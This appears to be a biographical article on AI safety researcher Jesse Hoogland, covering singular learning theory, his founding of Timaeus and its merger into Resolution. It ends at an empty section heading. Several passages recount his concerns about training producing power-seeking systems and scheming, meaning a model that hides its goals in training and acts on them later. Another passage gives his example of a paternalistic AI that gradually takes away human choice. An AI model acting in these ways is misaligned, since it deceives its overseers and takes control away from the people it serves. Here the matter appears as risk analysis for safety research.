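# Jesse Hoogland: from theoretical physics to co-founding Timaeus

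## Physics in Amsterdam and the mathematics he carried into AI

Jesse Hoogland trained as a physicist and works in AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems through research and policy. In 2023 he co-founded Timaeus, a non-profit that uses singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how neural networks acquire their abilities and how they will behave on new data. He became its executive director, and in June 2026 he also joined the founding team of Resolution, a larger non-profit that brings together researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

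Hoogland gave the fullest account of his early years in a February 2026 interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He was born in Amsterdam and spent a few years in the Netherlands before moving to the United States, where he lived for the rest of his childhood. He later returned to Amsterdam to study, taking a broad science bachelor's at Amsterdam University College and then a master's in theoretical physics, which he finished in 2021. According to Timaeus's October 2023 launch announcement, his master's was from the University of Amsterdam.

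At school Hoogland assumed he would end up in either AI or physics, and he put off the decision until the last minute. He told Hsu that he chose physics because it kept more options open and gives a person more confidence. He was recalling this some years later, after keeping his options open had worked out for him. Even during his master's he had not really made up his mind, and he worked on machine learning while studying physics. Both his theses applied statistical physics to learning machines, one to Boltzmann machines and the other to neural networks, as Hsu recalled from the titles. Hoogland proposed the subjects to his professors himself. His bachelor's supervisor, whom he names only as Marco, was a string theorist who was new to machine learning but knew some of the physics it borrows.

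### From magnets to Boltzmann machines

The physics starts with the Ising model, a simplified picture of a magnet. The model is a grid of atoms, each with a spin that points up or down, and two neighbours have a lower energy when their spins agree. Boltzmann's rule says that at temperature T, the probability of any arrangement of the whole grid is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is its total energy. Probability therefore falls exponentially as energy rises, and it falls faster when the grid is cold. A cold grid settles into arrangements where most spins line up, which makes the material magnetic. Above a critical temperature, the alignment disappears. Zhang (2024), in a thesis that uses restricted Boltzmann machines to study the Ising model, describes this change as a phase transition between a ferromagnetic and a paramagnetic phase.

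A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) keeps Boltzmann's rule and puts data where the magnet had spins. It is a neural network with two layers of units, each of which is on (1) or off (0). The visible units hold the data, for instance one unit per pixel of a black-and-white image. The hidden units correspond to nothing in the data directly; they are there to capture regularities among the visible ones. Every visible unit has a link to every hidden unit, and "restricted" refers to the absence of links within a layer. For visible units v and hidden units h, the energy of a configuration is

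E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ

where the W are the strengths of the links and the a and b are biases that make single units more or less likely to be on. The probability of the configuration is exp(−E)/Z, with Z the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The smallest possible machine has one visible and one hidden unit. If it has no biases and a link of strength 2, its energy is −2 when both units are on and zero in the other three configurations. The configuration with both units on then has weight exp(2), or about 7.4, and the others have weight 1 each, so their probabilities are 0.71 and just under 0.10 each. Training adjusts the strengths and biases until patterns that resemble the data have low energy and therefore high probability. With a hundred units, Z, the sum of the weights, has about 10³⁰ terms, so people who train these machines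 estimate it by random sampling, as physicists do with magnets.

John Hopfield's work links the magnet to the RBM. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts how, in 1982, he used the physics of spin glasses, disordered magnets in which some pairs of spins tend to align and others to point in opposite directions, to build a network that stores and recalls memories. Each memory is a low point of the network's energy. When the network starts from a fragment of a memory, it moves step by step to lower energy and fills in the rest. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* describes a Hopfield network as formally equivalent to a spin glass. Boltzmann machines added hidden units and randomness. *The Physics of Machine Learning* (Alexander, Bawabe and colleagues, 2021) uses the Ising model to introduce both kinds of network to physicists.

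Hoogland cited this lineage when Hsu asked about his theses. He called it typical physicists' arrogance to think the same tools would work for magnets and the mind, but defended the idea by saying that many of AI's founders came from physics. That is true of Hopfield but less true of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with him but trained in psychology. Hoogland also acknowledged that hardly anyone uses RBMs now.

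His bachelor's thesis dealt with a more specific link, between machine learning and the renormalization group, a procedure for describing a physical system at larger and larger scales. In its simplest form, one divides the grid of spins into small blocks, replaces each block with a single spin that follows the majority, works out the energy rule for the new, coarser grid, and repeats. Most details disappear, and those that remain govern the behaviour near a phase transition. They determine the critical exponents, numbers that describe how fast quantities such as the magnetization vanish as the temperature approaches its critical value. Mehta and Schwab (2014) had constructed an exact mapping between one version of this procedure and deep networks built out of RBMs, with hidden units acting as the coarser spins. The mapping shows that the two schemes can have the same mathematical form, but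 an RBM trained on data will not necessarily find a good coarse description. For the thesis, Hoogland wrote software that compared RBMs with standard renormalization methods, aiming to calculate critical exponents.

### The loss landscape

He came back to this kind of mathematics in the winter of 2022–23, when he took up SLT during a research fellowship. SLT studies the loss landscape. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss. For a network with two weights, the loss can be drawn as a surface above a plane, with a height for every pair of weights. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so their surfaces exist in spaces nobody can draw. The core idea of SLT, Hoogland told Daniel Filan (2024) in episode *38.2* of the podcast AXRP, is that the geometry of this surface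 is the key to understanding neural networks.

Textbook statistics simplifies that geometry by assuming that every change of the parameters changes the model. The loss is then shaped like a bowl near its lowest point, and with enough data the plausible parameter values form a bell curve around the bottom. Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are not regular. For example, a small network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b outputs abx, so the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give the function 6x.

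Suppose the correct output is 6x. The loss is then proportional to (ab − 6)², and the weights a and b that minimize it form a smooth curve rather than a single point. Moving along the curve doesn't change the loss. If the correct output is zero instead, the minimum consists of two straight lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. From the origin, one can move along either line without raising the loss, but changing both weights at once raises it. The origin is a singularity, a point where the set of best weights has no well-defined direction, and such points give the theory its name. The network is the same in both cases and only the data differ. In *Embryology of AI*, an interview with Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, Labenz introduces the theory through this dependence of the geometry on the training data.

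Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed SLT with students and collaborators over about two decades to cover models of this sort. Murfet, who set out the programme of applying it to AI alignment, explained to Filan why it is interesting in an earlier AXRP episode, *31*. Some of the free directions are dull, he said, because the network's architecture puts them everywhere. Those alone would be just a technical nuisance. The theory matters because different regions of the landscape, which correspond to different ways of solving the task, have different amounts of freedom.

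### Measuring the room near a minimum

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number used to compare regions of the loss landscape. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it, in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, from a quantity that Watanabe had defined for the whole landscape. In a small ball around a low point of the loss, the weight settings whose loss is within a tolerance e of the lowest value fill a certain volume. As e shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks roughly as e raised to the power k, where k is the LLC (in some cases there is an extra logarithmic factor).

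For a model with a single weight w and loss w², the loss stays below e when w lies between −e^(1/2) and e^(1/2), an interval of width 2e^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2e^(1/4). The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the coefficients. At e = 0.0001 the widths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the flatter valley, that of w⁴, is ten times as wide. At e = 0.00000001 the widths are 0.0002 and 0.02, so it is a hundred times as wide.

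This differs from "wide valleys are better", an older idea about why networks generalize, that is, why they work on data outside their training set. A loss of 0.01w² is a wide bowl, and at a tolerance of e = 0.0001 its width is 0.2, the same as for w⁴. But at e = 0.00000001 its width is 0.002, a tenth of the width for w⁴. Stretching a bowl multiplies the volume by a constant but doesn't change the exponent, which matters more as the tolerance falls. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the introduction to SLT that Hoogland wrote during the fellowship, he attacks the broad-valley explanation, then half apologises and grants that ordinary flatness is probably still a useful rough guide in practice.

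With more weights, Murfet's rule of thumb is to count squares and halve the total. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights, the LLC is 10/2 = 5. If only eight weights matter there and two are free, it is 4. For regular models the LLC is always half the number of weights, so it adds no information to the parameter count. In singular models it can take values that counting squares would not give. Lau and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to the square of one weight times the fourth power of another, which has an LLC of 1/4, less than the 1/2 that a single square gives. This is why Hoogland says that one can think of the LLC as an effective number of dimensions, but that it is a richer measure.

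A lower coefficient means more room near the minimum, and in SLT that makes a solution simpler. Lau and colleagues explain this in terms of information. The LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify the good weights when the tolerance halves. They also note that the LLC is always a rational number, which depends on a theorem of algebraic geometry called the resolution of singularities. The theorem replaces a tangled crossing with an untangled version that is easier to analyse. The organisation Hoogland joined in 2026 is named after both this theorem and a method of proof in logic, according to Irving in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

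### Free energy and a worked transition

The LLC matters for learning because of a trade-off familiar to physicists. SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. After n samples, a setting's probability is proportional to its initial probability times exp(−nL), where L is its loss. This is Boltzmann's rule again, with the loss as the energy and 1/n as the temperature. Hoogland titles the relevant part of his introduction "Learning is physics with likelihoods".

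To find the probability of a whole region of the landscape, one adds up the contributions of all the settings in it. Those that count are the ones whose loss lies within about 1/n of the region's minimum, because anything worse contributes exponentially little. By the definition of the LLC they fill a volume of about (1/n)^k. The total is then roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−k), where L is now the lowest loss in the region. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, whose leading terms are

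F = nL + k ln n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the data, while the second penalises complexity and grows far more slowly. For a regular model, where k is half the number of weights, the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. Hoogland objects that this criterion is wrong for almost every model people now care about.

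For example, region A might be simple and slightly inaccurate, with L = 0.10 and k = 2, and region B more accurate and more complex, with L = 0.09 and k = 10.

| Samples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 |

At 1,000 samples nearly all the probability is in A, and at 10,000 nearly all of it is in B. The switch, near 7,100 samples, is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The odds are still about 190 to 1 for A at 6,500 samples, but by 7,700 they are more than 220 to 1 for B. This jump in probability from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate is a Bayesian phase transition. It requires one region to be both more accurate and more complex than the other. If B had been simpler as well as more accurate, it would have had the lower free energy from the start,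 and no transition would have occurred.

The formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, so how well it applies to real systems depends on the terms it leaves out. Murfet told Filan that these smaller terms, which nobody can fully calculate, could in principle prevent the predicted jumps even in toy models. Hoogland was less concerned in his introduction. He said his background in statistical physics made a few trillion tokens, the word fragments on which language models train, seem much closer to infinity than to zero, and he noted that physicists have long used infinite limits to get good answers for finite systems. They did so, however, for systems whose corrections they had learned to estimate.

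He took more seriously the objection that developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Stochastic gradient descent starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error on a small batch of data. Training can also linger near one solution and then move to another. Researchers call this a phase transition too, but it happens over training steps rather than sample sizes, and no theorem establishes that the two coincide. Hoogland wrote that he was not sold on the idea that neural networks do Bayesian inference, and that its uncertain relation to gradient descent was his biggest source of doubt about the theory. Nearly two years later, when he was running an organisation built on SLT, he told Filan that much of the work was finding out how far the Bayesian predictions transfer.

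## From a health startup to AI safety research, 2021 to 2023

Hoogland finished his master's during the pandemic and had still not committed himself to AI. He co-founded a health-technology startup and worked on it for about a year while travelling and living in Europe, Brazil and elsewhere. He told Hsu that he left because he realised he didn't care about it. He didn't name the company or its product in the interview, and Timaeus didn't name them in its launch announcement, so it is hard to judge how the business was doing when he left.

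Hoogland had been thinking about AI safety for years. In 2015 he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. Hoogland thought somebody should work on the problem but that it was still a long way off. He became a regular reader of LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. Besides Bostrom, he names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as his main influences. He came to think there was less time left when the first assistants like Copilot, which write code alongside a programmer, appeared. He reasoned that if AI that could remake society was that close, he might as well work on the problem himself.

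He describes the feeling behind the decision as a rising sea of dread. When Hsu pressed him for the particular scenario that had frightened him, he didn't have one. It had seemed to him that the whole future was coming to depend on AI, and that any career he chose would soon run into it. The dread mostly lifted once he switched, and he says that on most days he doesn't take it home from work.

Hoogland's views were less settled in his 2022 forum comments than in this account. He wrote that if brains were much more efficient than computers, he would take that as a sign that human-level AI was further away and needed more theoretical breakthroughs, and he asked other readers for counterarguments.

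### MATS, Cambridge and the choice of a niche

In the winter of 2022–23 he joined the third cohort of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with an experienced mentor for two or three months. His mentor was Hubinger, whose writing had helped bring him there, and he stayed on for the extension programme. He shared a small, drafty office with Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research.

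Hoogland calls MATS the turning point and still thinks it is the best way into technical safety research. He recalls that almost everyone in his cohort is still in the field and that many have started organisations. But the programme had already selected these people, and they entered a much smaller field. He estimates that it had a few hundred researchers when he started and between one and two thousand by early 2026. After MATS he worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge, and he was still there in the summer of 2023.

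One of his future co-founders introduced him to SLT. He didn't tell Hsu which one, but Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is the most likely. In a 2023 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the team wrote that Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel had been the first to explain the theory's potential to alignment researchers, in a series of LessWrong posts.

Hoogland was already familiar with the theory's mathematics, notation and vocabulary from statistical physics. He says that dread gets a person in the door, and that curiosity is then enough to find a niche in which one is competitive. This was sensible career reasoning, since few people in AI safety had his training. But John, who was working with Hsu on the documentary they were filming, suggested that the theory might suit Hoogland better than it suited the problem, and that perhaps he had a hammer and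 everything looked like a nail. Hoogland answered that he believed the theory was right. He was less certain that it would develop, and reach the AI companies, quickly enough to matter.

### What he argued on the forum

*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the introduction to SLT that he wrote at MATS, addresses the old puzzle of why deep networks work on new data. Statisticians used to explain why a type of model works on new data by showing that it was too inflexible to fit noise. That explanation fails for deep networks, which can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are assigned at random, yet do well on new data when the labels are real.

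Hoogland's answer in the post is symmetry, meaning changes to the weights that don't affect the network's output. The interesting symmetries appear only at particular settings of the weights. Take a hidden unit that receives its input through one weight and passes its output through a second. If the second weight is zero, the unit contributes nothing, and the first weight can take any value. A large network can therefore switch off unneeded units and behave like a small one. He calls this a kind of internal model selection and argues that it can happen even if the training method isn't Bayesian.

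Readers pushed back in the comments. One gave the example of fitting a curve to three data points. A quadratic can pass through all three, and so can a 19th-degree polynomial, with many coefficients left free to vary. If free directions make a model simple, the two seem equally simple, yet nobody expects the 19th-degree polynomial to predict as well. Hoogland replied that the extra coefficients do count unless some further relation ties them together. The puzzle goes away when the loss is taken over all possible data, not just three points, because every coefficient then affects it. The LLC is then half the number of coefficients, which is 10 for the 19th-degree polynomial and 1.5 for the quadratic. If both can fit the data equally well, the quadratic is preferable under the theory.

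Hoogland ended the post with the hope that SLT would one day predict scaling laws, the empirical rules for how a model's loss falls as developers add data and computing power. When a reader asked about particular cases, he conceded that he might have made this work sound further along than it was.

### The summer of 2023

Hoogland and his future co-founders ran a two-week conference in Berkeley that June and July to bring the few specialists in SLT together with alignment researchers. According to the announcement, *Singularities against the singularity*, anyone with a technical undergraduate degree would be able to follow the first week. Its lectures would cover thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and catastrophe theory, which studies how smooth changes produce sudden jumps. The Topos Institute in Berkeley streamed these lectures. The second week covered one example in more depth, very small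 networks built to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Hoogland was one of the speakers.

About 140 people attended online and 40 in person, according to the team's proposal on Manifund, and the organisers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures. Filan, who attended only the lectures, remembered them as pretty fun. Writing for the host institute in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) said that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system, and how training builds it, would not solve alignment on its own, but that significant progress on alignment would probably need radical breakthroughs in that understanding.

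The conference led to a research agenda, which Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues set out on 12 July 2023 in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Most interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a network that has already been trained. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed studying how structure forms during training, by looking for phase transitions, or sudden changes, in the network. Hoogland and his colleagues did not think that all of a network's knowledge arises in these transitions, but their working hypothesis was that enough of it does to organise the whole study around them.

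In a podcast interview shortly after the conference, Hoogland explained how this related to safety. He said developers need to know when a model first acquires a dangerous capability or a bad value, because it may be hard to remove once established. He thought finding all the structure in a finished network would be intractable, but that watching each piece form would show researchers where to look.

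He also hoped for more control over training, and again used magnets as an analogy. As iron cools past its critical temperature, a tiny outside influence is enough to decide which way its north pole points, but reversing the magnetization later takes a much stronger field. If training has similar moments, a small intervention at the right time might settle how a model turns out. When the interviewer asked whether a slight difference in the weights could decide whether a model becomes deceptive, Hoogland said this was speculative. He gave the concrete example of the small superposition networks, which settle on one of several possible ways of storing their features at a transition. These networks are much simpler than language models, and when Timaeus launched that October, its founders acknowledged that nobody yet knew how common such transitions were or whether they made a good target for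 alignment.

That same month Hoogland posted *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, written with Stan van Wingerden. It explains Lau and colleagues' method for estimating the LLC and argues that the LLC measures a network's complexity better than usual measures such as the number of parameters or the curvature of the loss landscape. Having previously advocated the theory, Hoogland was now describing a method that people could run on their own models.

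### Why he thinks AI is dangerous

Hoogland explained his move to Hsu in February 2026, more than three years after he made it. The argument he considers safest is that AI able to do any cognitive work a person can do has some chance of arriving within five years, which would leave society little time to adapt. Small events could then have enormous consequences, and he compared the situation to bringing a burning match into a wooden house. People could misuse the systems, the systems could act maliciously themselves, or competition could leave everyone worse off without anybody doing anything wrong.

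This argument depends on fast progress, but not on any theory of what AI systems want. Hoogland called the speed of progress the biggest point of disagreement with people outside the field, who correctly remember that most technologies took longer than their promoters said. His main evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length had been doubling at a steady rate. Hoogland expected at least a few more doublings and forecast that within four years AI would manage tasks that take a person a full workday, and probably longer ones.

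He was too cautious. By December 2026, ten months later, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Doing a programmer's job is still harder than succeeding half the time at well-defined programming tasks.

Hoogland's explanation of why a capable system would work against people rests on training, not speed alone. A system's goals come from its training data instead of being written in by developers, and many different policies fit the same data. Suppose every training example is a positive number and the right answer is always six times that number. A model could learn to multiply by six, or to drop any minus sign and then multiply by six. The two rules agree on every example, but given −1, the first produces −6 and the second 6. Similarly, a system that shares its developers' aims and one that merely behaves well during training can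 look identical until circumstances change. Hoogland expects many of the policies that fit the data to involve power-seeking, because power is useful for almost any goal.

He thinks that much of the field has reduced this problem to one version, scheming, in which a model realises that it is in training, hides its real goals so that training won't change them, and acts on them after its release. He takes the possibility seriously but prefers the broader formulation in older writing by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Nate Soares, which starts from the many policies that fit. In his own example, which involves no deception, a system that is more capable than people and wants what is best for them might, like a parent, narrow their options to those it knows to be good, so that they slowly lose control. Hoogland calls such a system well aligned, though one could object that nobody intended it to take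 choices away. That objection supports his point that training may pick out a policy close to the intended one and still go wrong.

Hoogland sees some reasons for hope. Today's models first learn to predict text from the internet, which gives them some picture of what people want. A second stage of training then draws out one helpful personality. He worries that developers are putting a growing share of their computing power into the second stage, which could erase the human starting point that the first stage provides. He also suspects that alignment will look fairly simple in retrospect. Hsu was more pessimistic about this because he thinks the variety of possible minds is vast.

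Hsu asked Hoogland to talk about "p(doom)", the probability of a disastrous outcome, but said he didn't want a number because he found the idea rather stupid. Hoogland gave him a range anyway, 10 to 90%. His definition of doom covers extinction and futures in which a small population survives but humanity never reaches its potential.

In early 2026, Hoogland's median estimate was that AI would take over all of AI research in about five years, by early 2031. He thought three years was realistic and ten were possible. In the post that launched Resolution later that year, he and his colleagues wrote that AI companies' experimental programmes were unlikely to provide confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well.

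Despite these views, Hoogland was very uncertain when John asked whether he supported a pause in AI development. He said he would love to have more time and could imagine laws he would favour, but he feared that a remedy could do more harm than the problem, for example by causing permanent technological stagnation. John raised the counterargument that people die every day whom advanced AI might have saved. Hoogland replied that the answer depends on the total expected harm, and therefore on how likely one thinks disaster is. His own estimate ranges from 10 to 90%, so that calculation can't settle much for him either.

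Hsu said that his own p(doom) was probably about the same and only the "vibe" was different. He had grown up with bad computers and feared that nothing much would happen in his lifetime. He suggested to Hoogland that a species as imperfect as ours should aim to create something greater than itself, and he compared advanced AI to a son who goes off to do heroic things that his father didn't choose. He argued that such systems would have learned from everything people ever wrote down, and that even while exploring the universe they could stop and ask what Jesse would think.

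Hoogland saw a large gap between working out what he would think and acting on it. He said he comes from the same transhumanist tradition and is open to some kind of succession, but wants people to have a say in it. Otherwise, each attempt is a gamble that may produce a different alien mind. He attributed part of the disagreement to temperament. He said that people in AI safety are probably more neurotic than average, and that a tribe in unfamiliar territory does well to rely on its neurotic members. Hsu called that a good point and said he fully supported safety research.

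## Founding and running Timaeus

Hoogland and his co-founders began planning Timaeus in June 2023, the month their Berkeley conference opened, and announced it in late October. They named it after Plato's dialogue, which matches the elements that make up the world to regular solids. In the announcement, the organization conceded that Plato was wrong about this, but said the dialogue contained the beginnings of a better idea, that mathematics is unreasonably effective at describing nature.

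Hoogland became executive director. Stan van Wingerden, another Amsterdam physics graduate, took on operations and finances. He had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, handled strategy and outreach. Murfet, at the University of Melbourne, had established the research agenda.

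Murfet's formal position at the start is less clear, because two versions of the announcement differ. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Timaeus listed him as research director and a core team member, but on LessWrong it left him out of the core team and credited him only with establishing the agenda. The Effective Altruism Forum version is probably earlier, because it lists Jake Mendel, a collaborator, as an independent researcher, while the LessWrong version lists him at Apollo Research, which he joined after working independently. By February 2024, Timaeus was describing Murfet's Melbourne group as a close collaborator, so in practice he guided the research from a university post.

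Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant through Manifund. Evan Hubinger, one of the four people who led the grant, had been Hoogland's mentor at MATS and became one of Timaeus's two advisers, with David "Davidad" Dalrymple. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field of a few hundred people, but it makes the grant weaker evidence of what a disinterested funder would have thought of the theory. Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor, held and administered the money on the project's behalf. Timaeus had no office, and its people worked together through online seminars, a Discord server and regular meetings at workshops.

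None of this gave the founders experience building a research institute. When a reader of the announcement asked what they needed besides money, Murfet replied that he had supervised many students and run an academic group, but building a scientific institution was a "next-level problem". He asked for introductions to people who had done it.

### Money and staff

At launch the founders said they could use another $500,000, and that if the research went as they hoped, they would try to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024. The money came more slowly than that. In February 2024 Timaeus had six people and funding until October. It was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety and warned that it would lose excellent researchers in the long run as a result.

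Later that year the team returned to Manifund with *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request for $670,000 to cover eight months. Timaeus had already raised $800,000 from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. About three quarters of the new budget was for people and only $55,000 was for computing. The budget works out to roughly $157,000 a year for each full-time researcher and $121,000 for each full-time member of the core team and support staff, so the founders were not planning to pay themselves more than the people they hired.

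The appeal raised $80,680, or 12% of the target. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, commented that the team had executed impressively and quickly produced substantial research. But he said he didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach would work, and that he had seen other elegant approximations of neural networks explain little. If the approach proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice and change direction. Gleave disclosed that he was an informal adviser and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's co-working space.

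Hoogland changed direction, partly because of the shortfall. The proposal described four projects, and he put the team's effort into the last, a way to tell a model that has memorised a test from one that has learned the underlying skill. He expected to finish it by the end of March 2025. When he closed the grant in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped, he reported that the team had never published that project because other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas. The team hadn't built the backdoor detector it had proposed either, though someone else had completed a similar project with a closely related method. Some of the ideas went into other papers.

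Grants from larger funders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made up the difference. In February 2025, Timaeus reported about $2.5 million for the year, roughly 17 times its starting budget. It had eight staff and expected to have up to 12 soon.

The increase was to come from a hiring round that opened that January for a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer. Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 depending on experience and location, with some flexibility for exceptional candidates. Applicants did one or two paid four-hour exercises that imitated the job, then had a half-hour call with Hoogland and van Wingerden and a technical interview. They needed some familiarity with the research but not deep knowledge of SLT, which was sensible because very few people have it and the team could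 teach it.

Timaeus also told applicants that it would probably have an office in Berkeley or London within six months and would sponsor visas. A year later it was still remote-first, with hubs in Berkeley, London and Melbourne for those who wanted to work alongside others. Hoogland told Hsu in February 2026 that Timaeus had between 10 and 20 staff.

### The executive director's work

Hoogland's MATS profile describes him as leading several research projects at Timaeus while also working on outreach and operations. In the first months, he was the only core team member Timaeus named as a contributor to its papers; the other contributors were research assistants, Murfet's group and independent researchers. He was also the contact for prospective donors and, with van Wingerden, interviewed new staff.

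Timaeus also did a lot of outreach. By February 2024 the team had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and at several universities and AI safety organisations. A small non-profit can't train the largest models itself, so it can affect them only if the companies that train them, or researchers with access to them, adopt its methods. Part of Hoogland's job is therefore to look for researchers and laboratories that could use the tools. Timaeus has released its methods as a Python package with introductory notebooks, so people can try them without joining a collaboration.

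The founders aimed their events at established scientists. They thought that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and that a subject with so much mathematics and physics could attract such people. They held a four-day workshop in Amsterdam in September 2023, before Timaeus had officially launched, and scheduled a hackathon in Melbourne for October. In November, a seven-day conference in Oxford brought in academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. The organisers then spent two days introducing senior researchers to long-term open problems. Three months later, Timaeus still said its main bottleneck was a lack of senior people who could set directions and lead projects.

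### From two groups to one organisation

In 2024 Hoogland told Filan that Murfet's group in Melbourne worked on the theory and Timaeus worked on applications. The division was never strict. Murfet was the senior author of many of the papers Timaeus was writing, and in early 2025 Timaeus listed theoretical foundations among its research areas and planned a series of foundational papers.

Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. In August 2026 Hoogland wrote that Timaeus "has now merged into Resolution", a larger organisation that launched under the name Sequent. Resolution lists seven people on its founding team, starting with Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist. It lists Murfet as head of research at Timaeus, and Hoogland and van Wingerden without individual titles. Gietelink Oldenziel is not on the list. So Hoogland has gone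 from heading an independent organisation to being one of several founders of a larger one, whose research directors report to Irving.

The merger grew out of work that Timaeus and the Institute's Alignment Team had done together. Its founders argue that each group can supply what the other lacks. SLT might show when and where to intervene in training, but it can't specify what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight, the Alignment Team's specialty, is about giving useful feedback to models more capable than their supervisors. It can specify that behaviour, but it runs into trouble if nobody knows which habits a model is likely to learn from the feedback. The founders also thought small non-profits would struggle to automate their research or provide the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models.

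Resolution has far more money than Timaeus had. In July 2026, its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Timaeus once paid well below the field's norms, whereas Resolution says it pays well above those of non-profits and universities. Work on SLT continues at Resolution, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes one project in which AI agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of the resolution of singularities, the theorem behind the LLC. The proof took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in AI usage, nearly as much as the grant Timaeus started with.

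Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch, but it doesn't currently plan to recruit early-career researchers who need substantial mentorship, as Hoogland did when he joined MATS. The founders acknowledge that hiring experienced people away from other groups may reduce the opportunities for newcomers.

### Could the research speed up AI?

A better understanding of how networks learn could help companies build more capable ones. The founders admitted in the 2023 announcement that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability might accelerate AI in the medium term. They said they were seeking advice and would have "institutional forms" for handling the risk in place by the end of their first research sprint. Timaeus didn't describe any such arrangement in its progress update the following February.

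They saw a similar danger in outreach, since scientists they drew into alignment might end up advancing capabilities instead. They answered that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk on their own, so the open questions were when those scientists would begin to contribute and what they would work on. This is a fair defence against the charge of creating a new risk, but it also means Timaeus deserves less credit for its outreach. If the scientists are coming anyway, Timaeus can only bring them in sooner or point them towards better problems.

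One reader of the announcement wrote that publishing by default seemed risky, because interpretability might make systems dangerously powerful long before anyone understood them well enough to direct them. The team replied that it did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that it judged its current projects to pose no significant risk. Another reader favoured a strong presumption that this kind of research should be public.

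Since then the default has moved towards openness. In its 2024 funding proposal, Timaeus aimed to publish at the major conferences and journals unless concerns about capabilities weighed against it in a particular case, and it promised a risk assessment for each project. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly, after reviewing whether the work has harmful as well as beneficial uses. In both cases the researchers can still withhold a result, but neither statement specifies what kind of result would be too dangerous to release, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the researchers follow these policies.

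Hoogland gave Hsu a more general defence in February 2026, arguing that understanding helps safety more than it helps capabilities. There is good reason to think so, since a company can improve a model by trying many changes and keeping those that raise its scores, even if nobody knows why they work. Trial and error is much less useful against a failure that appears only after release, or that a model hides during testing, so an explanation of what training has produced would help more in those cases.

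The argument is weaker for some of what Timaeus set out to do. It wants to learn how patterns in training data become abilities and behaviour, so that developers can choose data that make models safer. A company could use the same knowledge to make models more capable. Even if a discovery helps safety more than capabilities, faster progress would leave less time to use it. That matters a great deal if, as Hoogland thinks, AI could take over AI research by about 2031.

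The merger has added another version of the worry, because Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen explains why a group of theorists joined despite fearing that work on automating alignment research might also improve AI in general. His best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing capabilities without advancing them. But he doesn't want the team's arrival to count as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else Resolution does, and he thinks efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence are generally more important than technical safety research.

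## What the research has found and what critics dispute

Timaeus started from the hypothesis that enough of a neural network's structure forms in phase transitions that researchers could organise the study of networks around them. In replies to readers of the launch announcement, the Timaeus team said it expected transitions of many sizes, from large ones that might change how the whole network computes to small ones that might only rearrange a few features. The risk was that researchers would find only a handful of large transitions. If the transitions that matter for alignment were small, detecting them would take far more computing power or much better ideas.

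### Dividing training into stages

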